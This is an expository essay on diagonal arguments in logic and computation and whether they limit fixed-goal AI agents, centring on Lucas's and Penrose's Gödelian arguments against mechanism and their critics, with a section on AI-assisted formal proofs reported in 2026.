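# Do diagonalization arguments set real limits on what fixed-goal AI agents can achieve?

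## What a diagonal argument is and what "fixed goal" means

A diagonal argument is a method of proof that takes a list and builds something the list leaves out, or takes a machine and builds a problem the machine gets wrong. Georg Cantor used it in the nineteenth century to prove that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel used it to prove that formal systems of arithmetic leave some questions unanswered, and Alan Turing used it to prove that some well-defined problems have no general solution by computer. Others have since applied it to minds and artificial agents. The philosopher John Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that no machine can match a human mind, and computer scientists have built cases in which AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised reward-maximising agent, behaves absurdly. The agents in such arguments usually pursue one goal that never changes,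 but it is not obvious how much that goal contributes to the failure.

### The diagonal move

Suppose that someone lists programs, each of which answers 0 or 1 on every input. The start of the list might look like this:

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Program 2 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Program 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
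| Flipped diagonal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row flips every digit on the diagonal, which holds each program's output on the input with its own number. The new row therefore differs from program 0 on input 0, from program 1 on input 1, and so on, however long the list is. Program 3 matches it on the first three inputs and is wrong only on the last. The argument guarantees only that each program makes at least one mistake, at a known input. Stronger versions, which force a mistake at every step, need a more elaborate construction.

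With numbers in place of digits the same move takes one line. Let f(i, x) be the output of program i on input x, and define

g(x) = f(x, x) + 1.

If g were program j on the list, then g(j) would equal f(j, j). But g(j) is defined as f(j, j) + 1, so g is not on the list.

The conclusion depends on the list. *Recursive Functions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies the argument to the primitive recursive functions, roughly those that a program can compute using only loops of a length known in advance. A program can easily compute g by finding definition number x, working out its value at x, and adding 1. The argument therefore shows only that this class leaves out some computable functions, and a richer programming language can express g.

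No program can list all the programs that always finish. If one could, g would also always finish and would have to appear on the list, which is a contradiction. Sterkenburg (2026) gives this argument in *Solomonoff Induction* and avoids the contradiction by also admitting programs that may run forever. A program can list all programs in this larger class, and a single universal program can run any of them. The list then includes g as some program j, without contradiction, because program j never finishes on input j and so has no output there that g would have to differ from.

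A list of the computable sequences exists, but no finite procedure can write it out. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) warned against using the flipped diagonal to argue that no such list exists, because that argument wrongly assumes that the flipped diagonal is computable. His own proof leaves the digits unflipped. He supposed a machine that copies out the diagonal and showed that it gets stuck when it reaches its own number, because it must then copy a digit that it has not yet written. Self-reference can therefore stall a machine even when no flipped digit contradicts it.

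### The halting problem

The best-known diagonal argument about computers concerns whether programs stop. Suppose that a program h could take any program and any input and always answer correctly whether the program halts on that input. Someone could then write a program q that works as follows:

1. On input p, run h to find out whether p halts on its own code.
2. If the answer is yes, loop forever.
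3. If the answer is no, stop.

When q runs on q, it loops if h answers that it halts, and halts if h answers that it loops. Either way h is wrong, so no such h exists. Logicians call a problem like this undecidable, meaning that no program answers every instance of it correctly.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the halting problem nor the familiar proof of its undecidability in Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually cite as the source. Turing designed his machines to run forever. The closest he came was to prove that whether a machine will ever print a given symbol is undecidable, which is nearly the same question as whether it halts. Stephen Kleene published the familiar proof in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

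The theorem rules out a single procedure that decides whether any given program halts, but many individual cases are easy. If a program halts, running it long enough will show that. If a program enters an exact loop, the repetition shows that it will never halt, as Hamkins and Nenu observe. The hard cases are therefore programs that run forever without repeating.

Halting is also limit-computable, which means that a program can make successive guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though with no signal that they have settled. The program guesses "never halts", runs the program being tested, and changes its guess if that program stops, so the guess changes at most once. Sterkenburg raises the lack of a signal as an objection to predictors that are only limit-computable. Anyone who has to issue a prediction must stop refining it at some point, and if a program chooses that point,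 the result is an ordinary computable predictor that a diagonal argument can defeat.

The problem becomes decidable with a deadline. To find out whether p halts on its own code within a million steps, one can run p for a million steps and look. A version of q could still defeat a much faster checker by running it, doing the opposite of its output and finishing before the deadline. But this fails against a checker that runs p for the full million steps, because q would reach the deadline before it got the answer. So under a time limit, a diagonal construction needs more computing time than the machine it is meant to defeat.

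### Gödel, Rice and Kleene

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a computer can check whether any supposed proof is correct. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's theorems apply to every consistent formal system F that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. The account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* starts from the diagonal lemma. Give every sentence D a code number, ⌜D⌝. Then for any property A of numbers that F can express, there is a sentence D such that

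F ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where "F ⊢" means "F proves". Choose for A the property of coding a sentence that F does not prove. The lemma then yields the Gödel sentence of F, a sentence G with

F ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

*First incompleteness theorem.* If F is consistent, F does not prove G. If F also proves no false statement of the form "there is a number with such-and-such a checkable property", F does not prove ¬G either. (J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that, with a slightly different sentence, consistency alone is enough.)

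*Second incompleteness theorem.* If F is consistent, F does not prove Cons(F), the arithmetical sentence that expresses F's consistency. The reason is short. F can prove Cons(F) → G, so a proof of Cons(F) would give a proof of G, which the first theorem excludes. (This theorem needs slightly more arithmetic in F than the first.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution with the common description of G as a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, since the lemma guarantees only that the two sides of the formula have the same truth value. It also explains that the theorem does not reveal truths nobody can prove. G is unprovable *in F*, but adding G to F as an axiom gives a system that proves it immediately, and that system has a new Gödel sentence of its own. The second theorem does not rule out establishing F's consistency by other means. The incompleteness theorems also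 do not apply to some useful theories. Alfred Tarski showed that the arithmetic of the real numbers with addition and multiplication is complete.

Henry Gordon Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the halting result from stopping to behaviour in general. Write φᵢ for the function that program i computes, and let I be a set of programs that depends only on behaviour, so that if i is in I and φⱼ is the same function as φᵢ, then j is in I as well. The theorem is that

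if I is neither empty nor the set of all programs, then I is undecidable.

In words, no program can read arbitrary code and always tell correctly whether that code has a given behavioural property, except when all programs have the property or none do. The proof splices programs together. Take a program a that has the property, and build one that first runs x on its own code and then, if that ever finishes, behaves like a. A checker for the property would thereby reveal whether x halts. (If a program that never outputs anything has the property, run the argument on its opposite.)

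"Never takes a forbidden action" is a property of this kind, so the theorem applies to attempts to certify AI programs. But the research note *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* lists the usual workarounds: check behaviour only up to a set number of steps, restrict the class of programs, or accept a checker that sometimes returns no verdict.

Kleene's recursion theorem, of 1938, is a positive result. Its most useful form for present purposes is that

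for every partial computable function f(x, y) there is a program n with φₙ(y) = f(n, y) for all y.

("Partial" means that f may have no value on some inputs, in which case neither side has a value.) Suppose a programmer writes instructions with a blank for some program's code. The theorem guarantees a finished program that behaves as though its own code filled the blank. With f(x, y) = x, it yields a program that prints its own code. The logician Robert Soare, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests picturing the proof as "a diagonal argument that fails", because the altered diagonal is already on the list, and the entry where it appears is the self-referring program. An agent's program can therefore reason about its own code without being given a copy. It can also run a supposed predictor on that code and do the opposite of what is predicted.

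### Agents, goals and programs

At each step, an agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that scores how well things are going. We can model the environment as a program or a probability distribution. Turing (1950) described a "child machine" that learns from such signals, becoming more likely to repeat whatever led up to a reward. An agent's policy, π, is the rule that gives its next action for every history h of actions, observations and rewards. A fixed-goal agent chooses its actions to score well on one unchanging measure of success, such as total reward over its lifetime.

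Diagonalising against such an agent is simple. Suppose it has two actions, left and right, and follows a computable policy π without randomness. The environment runs π on the history so far to compute the agent's next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The agent gets 0 at every step, even if it notices the pattern and reacts, because running π also predicts the reaction.

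Nothing in this construction refers to what the agent wants. It needs only the program that turns histories into actions, and an agent that changes its goals has one of those too. Suppose that U(h) is the goal the agent has come to hold after history h, and that A(u, h) is the action it takes in pursuit of goal u. Its policy is

π(h) = A(U(h), h),

and if U and A are computable, so is π. The environment can run it as before.

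Turing raised the same puzzle about learning machines. If a machine's rules completely describe how it will react whatever happens to it, how can learning change them? He answered that the full rules never change. Learning changes only less ambitious rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. An agent's goals can likewise change while its program stays fixed. Two agents can also share a goal but run different programs, and an environment designed to defeat the first may be harmless to the second.

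Goals still matter here. A reward of 0 is a failure only by some measure, and an agent that revises its goals may stop caring about the reward it is denied. Revisions may also come from people or from a physical source of chance, in which case the agent's code alone does not determine what it will do. A fixed-goal agent can also take advice and toss coins, so this does not fully separate the two kinds of agent. How much either point matters depends on the particular construction.

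### Four questions for each case

1. What stays fixed? It may be a program, a formal system, a prior (a starting assignment of probabilities) or a goal. The left-right environment fixes a program, and an argument against fixed goals as such would have to do more.

2. Who or what supplies the counterexample? The left-right environment contains a working copy of the agent, which few natural surroundings do. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, note that safety research models worst-case guarantees as games against an ideal adversary. That is sensible where a real adversary might turn up. Elsewhere the counterexample may exist only as a mathematical object. Their survey also separates diagonal results, which they class under deduction, from limits on induction such as the no-free-lunch theorems, where the difficulty comes from the sheer number of possible patterns and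 nobody need be working against the machine.

3. Does the failure survive time limits, randomness and tolerance of small errors? If the left-right environment has less computing time than the agent, it cannot finish its simulation. If the agent tosses a fair coin that the environment cannot foresee, it earns half the available reward on average instead of none. Tolerance of error matters most where the argument guarantees only a single mistake. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that deductive impossibilities rule out 100% guarantees of security, which is compatible with very good odds.

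4. Could another agent have done better on the same problem? In the left-right environment, a rival that runs π and does the opposite collects the full reward at every step (and has a bad environment of its own). Regret measures the gap. For predictors, Sterkenburg defines it as R = L₁ − L₂, where L₁ is the predictor's total loss on a sequence and L₂ is the rival's. One standard loss is −log p, with p the probability that the predictor gave to what then happened. Taking logarithms to base 2, a predictor that gives every next digit even odds loses one bit per digit. On a sequence with a pattern that a rival knows, its regret after a thousand digits is a thousand bits. On the tosses of a fair coin it loses exactly as much, and no rival can expect to lose less.

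## Lucas's argument that no machine can match a mind

Mechanism is the thesis that a machine can match the human mind, at least in its mathematical reasoning. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem refutes mechanism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that if he was right, nobody could build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a person, even in principle. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, traces the idea to the logician Emil Post, who dated his own version to 1924 and on reflection rejected the conclusion. Lucas, however, presented it without hesitation as a proof. Most mathematical logicians think that the proof fails, but they disagree about where, and Lucas took some encouragement from their disagreement.

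### The argument in six steps

1. A machine has a finite number of parts and works by definite rules. The statements of arithmetic that it can produce as true are therefore the theorems of some formal system F.
2. A machine that matched a mind would have to produce the truths of simple arithmetic, since minds can. So F contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply.
3. F is consistent. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, and a machine that asserted everything would be a hopeless model of a mind.
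4. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove its own Gödel sentence G. The machine therefore cannot produce G as true.
5. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
6. So the person can do something that the machine cannot. The same reasoning applies to any machine, and no machine matches the mind.

Lucas wants to show only that minds and machines differ, and he leaves open which is better. One failure is enough for this purpose. He expected machines to outdo people in nearly every other respect, and he admitted that the question on which they fail is "niggling, even trivial". He compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist moves first by proposing a definite machine, and Lucas answers with that machine's Gödel sentence. The mechanist may add the sentence to the machine as a new axiom, but the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence.

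Randomness does not help the mechanist much. Lucas lets the machine choose moves by coin toss, but only among those its rules allow, and he takes F to be everything the machine could prove under any sequence of tosses. If the tosses could also select invalid moves, the machine would sooner or later "prove" something false.

Limits on time and memory are a harder problem for Lucas, because steps 1 and 5 assume that both the machine and the person have unlimited amounts of each. *Diagonal Anti-Mechanist Arguments* (Kashtan, 2020) quotes the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, who doubts that any plausible version of mechanism is precise enough for Gödel's theorem to refute, because applying the theorem to people and to machines takes so many idealisations. David Boyer observed that everything a person says in a lifetime is finite, so a machine could reproduce it. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003),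 a retrospective first read at a conference in 1990, Lucas replies that copying a dead man is easy and that the question is what a living one could still go on to do. That is a reasonable question, but Lucas himself accepts that the Gödel sentence of a machine as complicated as a brain might be too long for anyone to work out, and he suggests that other mathematicians could help. His argument therefore concerns abilities that no actual person or machine has.

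### The missing premise

The weak step is the fifth. Gödel's reasoning, when somebody writes it out in full, does not establish G. It establishes

Cons(F) → G,

where Cons(F) expresses F's consistency. F proves this conditional as well, which is how Gödel reached his second theorem. Up to this point the person and the machine are level. To get ahead, the person needs to know Cons(F), and nothing in Gödel's proof supplies it.

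Hilary Putnam published this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared, against similar remarks by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Lucas states it as a charge that he moves illegitimately from

I can see that (Cons(F) → G)

to

Cons(F) → I can see that G.

The first statement is true. The second would require a person to recognise that F is consistent whenever it is, and there is no sign that people can do this. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built a system that turned out to be inconsistent. Krajewski also cites NF, W. V. Quine's set theory, whose consistency was still an open question when Krajewski wrote. Randall Holmes has since proved NF consistent, and Sky Wilshaw checked his proof by computer in 2024. Nobody had been able to settle the question just by looking at NF from outside, and the proof took years of work on the theory.

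Lucas first answered that people may reasonably assert their own consistency. They sometimes contradict themselves, but they withdraw one of the statements when they notice, so their contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies". He adds that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency inside the system, and that a mind may use informal arguments. But a machine could also be confident of its consistency on informal grounds, in the sense of acting on the assumption without having derived it. Lucas holds that a mind that was a machine could not conclude that it was consistent, whereas a mind that is not a machine is under no such restriction. He therefore justifies the premise that the mind is consistent by assuming that it is not a machine, which is what he is trying to prove.

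In the retrospect, Lucas argues that the mechanist, who proposes a machine as a model of the mind, ought to vouch for its consistency. Lucas can then accept that premise "on the word of the mechanist". Alternatively, he can ask the mechanist whether the machine would assert its own Gödel sentence, G. If the mechanist says yes, the machine is inconsistent and cannot be a model of the mind. If the mechanist says no, there is a sentence that the machine does not prove, so it is consistent and G is true.

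The logician Hao Wang objected that the mechanist may have no way of knowing whether a machine is consistent. No program can list all the consistent machines and no others, let alone decide whether any given machine is consistent. If a program could produce such a list, a second program could list the Gödel sentence of every machine on it. Those sentences are all true, so the second program would itself be a consistent machine. It would then produce its own Gödel sentence, which Gödel's theorem forbids. Lucas replied that we may still be able to tell in some cases, and he cited Gerhard Gentzen's proof that ordinary arithmetic is consistent.

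He is right about Gentzen's proof, and anyone who accepts it may assert the Gödel sentence of arithmetic. But a machine with Gentzen's extra principle (a form of induction that arithmetic lacks) can give the same proof and assert the same sentence. A machine can also rely on the mechanist's word, since, as Krajewski points out, a program can carry out the routine of asking the question about G and drawing the conclusion from the reply.

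### Fallible machines and sentences about Lucas

Turing had already considered an argument of this kind in 1950. He answered that people also get things wrong, and that beating one machine is a "petty triumph" when other machines could answer the question it failed. Lucas answers the second point well. Mechanism claims that one particular machine matches the mind, so he only has to beat whichever machine the mechanist names, even if another machine could have answered the question.

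Turing's remark about error is harder to dismiss, because Gödel's theorem restricts only consistent systems. Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system can prove any statement, while people are selective about what they will say. He also considered a machine that hides its contradictions by following a rule, such as rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs, but he found this too arbitrary to count as reasoning. Krajewski finds it very implausible that people are hopelessly inconsistent, but he notes that people contradict themselves without inferring everything, and that some logical systems behave the same way. Large computer programs contain bugs that cause no trouble in ordinary use, and a contradiction in our principles might go unnoticed in the same way.

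Putnam later added that Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs that can retract their answers. A simple example is a program that accepts every sentence of the form "all numbers have property P", where P is something it can check, and withdraws a sentence if it finds a counterexample. The Gödel sentence of any system has this form, so if the system is consistent, even this crude program accepts the system's Gödel sentence and never withdraws it. The program's answers are limit-computable, like the guesses about halting.

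Lucas had considered machines that adopt axioms provisionally, and he claimed that "we can set about doing a Gödel" on them too. He was partly right. For a program M that revises its opinions, one can construct a sentence D that is true exactly when M does not settle on accepting D. If M never settles on a falsehood, D is true and M does not settle on it. But to know that D is true, a person has to know that M never settles on a falsehood, which is a stronger assumption than consistency and harder to justify.

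C. H. Whiteley, in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas, called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and applied it to Lucas himself, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself if he asserted it. If he is consistent, he does not assert it, so the sentence is true and everyone else can say so. Other people can therefore do something that Lucas cannot, but nobody would conclude that they have a different kind of mind.

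Lucas could reply that Whiteley's sentence is defective in the same way as the liar paradox, "This statement is untrue". In the retrospect he dismisses that paradox because nobody can say what the statement is until they know what it denies. Gödel's sentence avoids this problem because it refers to itself through arithmetic, and its key notion, provability in F, has an exact definition. Whiteley's sentence has neither feature, since "Lucas can consistently assert" is ordinary English. But if somebody found an exact definition of what Lucas can assert, in the form of a program that lists it, Whiteley's sentence would have a precise counterpart, a Gödel sentence for Lucas. He escapes that sentence only if no such program exists, which is the conclusion he is arguing for.

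### Being a machine without knowing which

Paul Benacerraf examined Lucas's argument in 1967 and reached a weaker conclusion. Gödel's theorem implies that a person cannot be equivalent to a consistent machine, know which machine it is, and be able to prove its consistency all at once. A person might still be a consistent machine but never be able to find out its program. According to Krajewski, Saul Kripke saw nothing paradoxical in this, because a person who had the program could distinguish what they can really prove from what they only think they can prove.

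Krajewski illustrates the possibility by imagining robots that have evolved on the Moon for many generations, one of which, Luke, happens to have exactly Lucas's mathematical abilities. Luke's program is too intricate for anyone to understand, and nobody can show that he and Lucas are equivalent. Lucas may say that if Luke is consistent, Luke's Gödel sentence is true, and Luke may say the same about Lucas.

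Lucas answered that a mechanist who refuses to specify the machine has not said anything definite, and that the Gödelian argument would work on any consistent machine anyway. The first point is a fair complaint against mechanism as a scientific theory, which explains very little if nobody can ever specify the machine. But it does not defend the proof, because Lucas set out to show that no suitable machine exists, and one could exist even if nobody could identify it.

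### Why a general method defeats itself

The objections so far leave Lucas free to hope for a better method, perhaps one that does not use Gödel sentences at all. A theorem of Krajewski's excludes this for any method that a program could carry out. Number the machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Let S(n) be the set of arithmetical sentences that Mₙ produces as true, and let C be the set of numbers n for which S(n) is consistent. A method for beating machines is a function r that takes the number of a machine and returns a sentence. Assume that

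1. a program computes r (and may run forever on some inputs);
2. r(n) exists for every n in C;
3. for every n in C, the sentence r(n) is not in S(n).

*Theorem.* The set A of all the answers that r gives is inconsistent.

*Proof.* Suppose A is consistent. A program can list A by running r on all numbers in parallel, so A = S(k) for some machine Mₖ. Since A is consistent, k is in C, so r(k) exists. By the third assumption, r(k) is not in S(k), which is A. But r(k) is one of the answers that r gives, so it is in A, which is a contradiction.

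The proof uses a diagonal argument against the person who hoped to use one, by applying the method to itself. The theorem holds whether or not the method's answers are true.

If Lucas mistakes an inconsistent machine for a consistent one and answers it with its Gödel sentence G, he asserts a falsehood. G is true only if the machine does not prove G, but an inconsistent machine proves every sentence, including G. That proof is finite and has a code number, so simple arithmetic is enough to verify it and refute Lucas's assertion.

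Lucas could reject the first assumption. In the retrospect he distinguishes a fully specified procedure, which a machine could run, from "a certain style of arguing" that intelligent people can pick up and extend to new cases. Krajewski regards this as circular, because a style of arguing that no program could reproduce is the very non-mechanical ability that Lucas wanted to establish. That objection seems right. Still, the theorem only rules out using a computable rule to beat every consistent machine without being inconsistent oneself. It does not show that mechanism is true, or that a person is inconsistent for beating one particular machine that they have good reason to think consistent.

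### Adding Gödel sentences again and again

A mechanist might try to get ahead of Lucas by putting all the Gödel sentences in at once. Start with a system F₀, add the statement that it is consistent, and repeat:

Fₙ₊₁ = Fₙ + Cons(Fₙ).

Let F_ω be the system that contains all of these. It proves the Gödel sentence of every Fₙ. But a program can still list the axioms of F_ω, so F_ω has a Gödel sentence of its own. Adding that sentence gives F_ω₊₁, and the process continues. The stages after the finite ones are numbered by transfinite ordinals, starting with ω.

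Turing showed in 1939 that every true statement of the form "all numbers have property P", with P checkable, becomes provable in this process by stage ω + 1, given a suitable way of describing the stages. These statements include the Gödel sentence of every consistent system. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that the process yields every truth of arithmetic when each stage adds the stronger principle that a statement holds for all numbers if the system proves it for each number separately.

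This does not get around Gödel's theorem, as the construction in Turing's proof shows. Given a property P, the proof constructs a rule that names a sequence of systems and checks P for one number after another. As long as the checks succeed, the rule names F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. If a check fails, it names the system T⁺ instead, where T is the combination of everything that the rule names and T⁺ is T + Cons(T). (Kleene's recursion theorem allows a rule to refer to itself like this.) If P failed for some number, T would contain T⁺ and would therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent system can do. T⁺ can prove all of this and has Cons(T) as an axiom, so it proves that P never fails.

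If P holds for every number, the rule is an odd description of the ordinary sequence, and T⁺ is a system at stage ω + 1. But anyone who wants to know whether to trust T⁺ must first know whether P holds for every number, which was the original question.

Douglas Hofstadter used the transfinite stages to argue against Lucas. He argued that a person will also fail at some point to see how to continue, because Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene had proved that no program can name all the ordinals the process needs. Lucas replied that this assumes people are as limited as machines, and that he only needs the next step after whatever the mechanist proposes. Shapiro concluded that the transfinite stages support neither side. Naming the next system is easy, but the person still needs a reason to believe that the last one was consistent.

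### A proof of consistency inside arithmetic

A paper of November 2026 challenges a premise that both sides had accepted, that a system such as ordinary arithmetic cannot establish its own consistency. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, works with Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard formal system for the whole numbers. Gödel expressed its consistency as a single sentence, Cons(PA): for every x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov instead treats consistency as an endless series of claims, one for each number n, that n does not code such a proof. He proves the series by means of what he calls a selector proof. It consists of a program s that takes n and writes out a proof of the nth claim, together with one ordinary proof in PA that s always succeeds:

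PA ⊢ ∀x (s(x) is a proof that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1).

The obvious argument for PA's consistency is that its axioms are true, its rules preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is false. PA cannot state this argument, because Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. But PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. So the program s takes a derivation, works out how complex its formulas are, picks a definition of truth that covers them, and shows line by line that every formula in the derivation is true. The last line therefore cannot be 0 = 1.

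Artemov accepts that, by Gödel's second theorem, PA does not prove Cons(PA). But he thinks Cons(PA) is a stronger claim than consistency, because PA cannot restrict "for every x" to the ordinary whole numbers, and only those code real proofs. He concludes that the result dismantles Lucas's argument and the later version by the physicist Roger Penrose.

It does not change Lucas's steps. Step 4 needs only that PA does not prove its Gödel sentence. This follows from Artemov's concession that PA does not prove Cons(PA), since PA proves the two sentences equivalent. Step 5 still requires the person to know Cons(PA). To infer it from the selector proof, they would have to assume that whatever PA proves about each number separately is true of all numbers. PA cannot prove this principle about itself, so a person who adopts it is still trusting PA.

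The new proof does bear on a different claim of Lucas's. He thought it natural that machines, unlike minds, should be "unable to reflect fully on their own performance and powers". But a machine running PA can examine any derivation it produces, show that it does not end in a contradiction, and prove that the examination always succeeds. However, Artemov describes a much simpler program with the same formal property. It checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If x does not, the program writes out the calculation that shows this. If x does, the program derives the required claim from the contradiction, since anything follows from a contradiction. PA proves that this program always succeeds too, and the same method would work for an inconsistent system. Artemov excludes it by requiring a meaningful argument behind the formal one, and his own proof meets that requirement. But a person who finds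 his argument convincing already believes that the axioms of PA are true.

### What the argument predicts about AI in mathematics

Taken at face value, Lucas's argument implies only one limit on mathematical machines, which is that no consistent machine will ever produce its own Gödel sentence. It gives no reason to expect machines to have trouble with any famous open problem, because a theorem that people can prove from the usual axioms is also a theorem of any machine that has those axioms and the usual rules. Others drew bolder conclusions from Gödel. The logician Paul Rosenbloom wrote in 1950 that there are problems machines cannot solve, and that "brains are indispensable".

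The record of 2026 is hard to reconcile with the bolder view. On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post written the next day, reports that the company had formulated its results fully in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. There was also progress on the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. In August Anthropic reported that its model Claude had been asked to resolve the hypothesis and had failed, but had found a smaller new result. In October Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) described an AI proof of a weaker relative of the hypothesis, which human experts had managed to understand. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released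 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude.

The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs had checked the proof. Nobody has a readable version. Alpöge tried to produce one, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026).

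A human did contribute. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the process. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a comparison with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

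None of this contradicts Gödel or step 4. Lean is a formal system, and it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. The Riemann hypothesis has the same logical form as a Gödel sentence, since it is equivalent to a statement that every number has some checkable property. So this form alone does not make a truth impossible for a machine to prove.

The Riemann proof also gave people a practical reason to ask whether a particular machine was consistent, a question whose answer step 5 takes for granted. Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to check every proof. A bug that let the kernel accept a false proof would make the system inconsistent in practice, even if the logic behind it were sound. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of bugs in the kernel and other checkers that year, after AI models had become good at finding them. Lean's developers encouraged people to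 write more checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner created one with a formal proof of its correctness, which the communities used on the Riemann proof. Their confidence in the result therefore rested partly on that formal proof and partly on the agreement of several separately written programs.

Even a machine that asserted its own Gödel sentence and gave good reasons would not have persuaded Lucas that a machine can match a mind. He allowed that people might build a system so complicated that it answered questions about its Gödel sentence correctly, but wrote that it would then no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act", and its builders would have created a mind.

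## Penrose's second argument and Gödel's disjunction

Lucas's argument required him to know that any machine put in front of him was consistent, but he had no way to know this. The physicist Roger Penrose tried to solve this problem in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), which contains two arguments against mechanism. In the first, Penrose claims that if a formal system F captured human mathematical reasoning, people could examine F and see that its axioms were true and its rules valid. The philosopher David Chalmers objected, in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), that a simulation of a whole brain would not look like a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert such a program into an equivalent system of axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the original program, and nobody could see whether they were valid.

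Penrose's second argument relies on the premise that our own methods of proof are sound, meaning that they lead only to truths. It does not require anyone to examine F. Chalmers thought it much more challenging than Lucas's argument and noted that most commentators had missed it.

### Supposing that I am F

Let "I am F" abbreviate the claim that F proves exactly the statements that people can in principle prove. A mathematician who is shown F could then reason as follows:

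1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with one more axiom, "I am F". On my supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. F′ is therefore consistent. By Gödel's theorem its Gödel sentence, G(F′), is true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now proved the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′)". On my supposition F proves everything I can prove, so F proves this conditional.
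6. F′ contains F, so it proves the conditional too, and it has "I am F" as an axiom. So F′ proves G(F′), which contradicts step 4.
7. I am therefore not F, and the same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

The argument has to go through F′. If the mathematician used the supposition "I am F" to establish the Gödel sentence of F itself, that would only show that a stronger system can prove the Gödel sentence of a weaker one, which is routine. Step 3 makes the supposition part of the system, so the system ends up proving its own Gödel sentence.

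Chalmers read the argument as showing that nobody could *know* that they were F. In his reply to critics, Penrose (1996) argued for the stronger conclusion that nobody could *be* F, for any system F that people could come across. He said the mathematician only has to suppose "I am F", not know it.

### The same contradiction without a machine

Chalmers located the fault in step 2. He showed that a reasoner who is certain of their own consistency runs into a contradiction even if nobody supposes that they are a machine. Write B(A) for "I believe A", where belief means the kind of certainty that a proof gives. Assume that the reasoner knows basic arithmetic and that

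- whenever they can assert A, they can also assert B(A);
- they know that they believe whatever follows by simple logical steps from their beliefs;
- they know that if they believe A, they believe that they believe it;
- they assert that they are consistent, that is, ¬B(0 = 1).

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S for which the reasoner can prove S ↔ ¬B(S). The reasoner then argues: "If I believed S, I would believe that I believe it. I would also believe that I do not believe it, because that follows from S. So I would believe a contradiction. But I am consistent, so I do not believe S. That is equivalent to S, so S is true." Since the reasoner has asserted S, they can also assert that they believe it, which contradicts their proof that they do not.

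This is the proof of Gödel's second theorem with belief in place of provability. Chalmers adapted it from a result of Martin Löb's, at the suggestion of Daryl McCullough. No step requires a program that generates the reasoner's beliefs, so a mind with non-computable powers would reach the same contradiction. Penrose therefore cannot attribute his contradiction to the supposition "I am F". Chalmers concluded that we may well be sound but cannot know it with certainty. Krajewski regards this as a genuine consequence of Gödel's work and calls it "Gödel's Unknowability Thesis". Mathematicians can still be very sure of their own consistency, because the derivation starts only if they assert it as a theorem.

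Penrose replied that the point of a proof is to create belief, so it would be odd if mathematicians could not trust their own methods. To avoid the paradox, he proposed that a reasoner may assert only statements that a particular computation never halts, which he called P-sentences. They have the form "all numbers have property P", where P is checkable, and they include Gödel sentences. He imagined an oracle that asserts all the true P-sentences and no false ones. The oracle can privately believe that it is always right. The sentence S does not lead it into contradiction, because "the oracle does not believe S" is not a P-sentence, so the oracle may not assert it.

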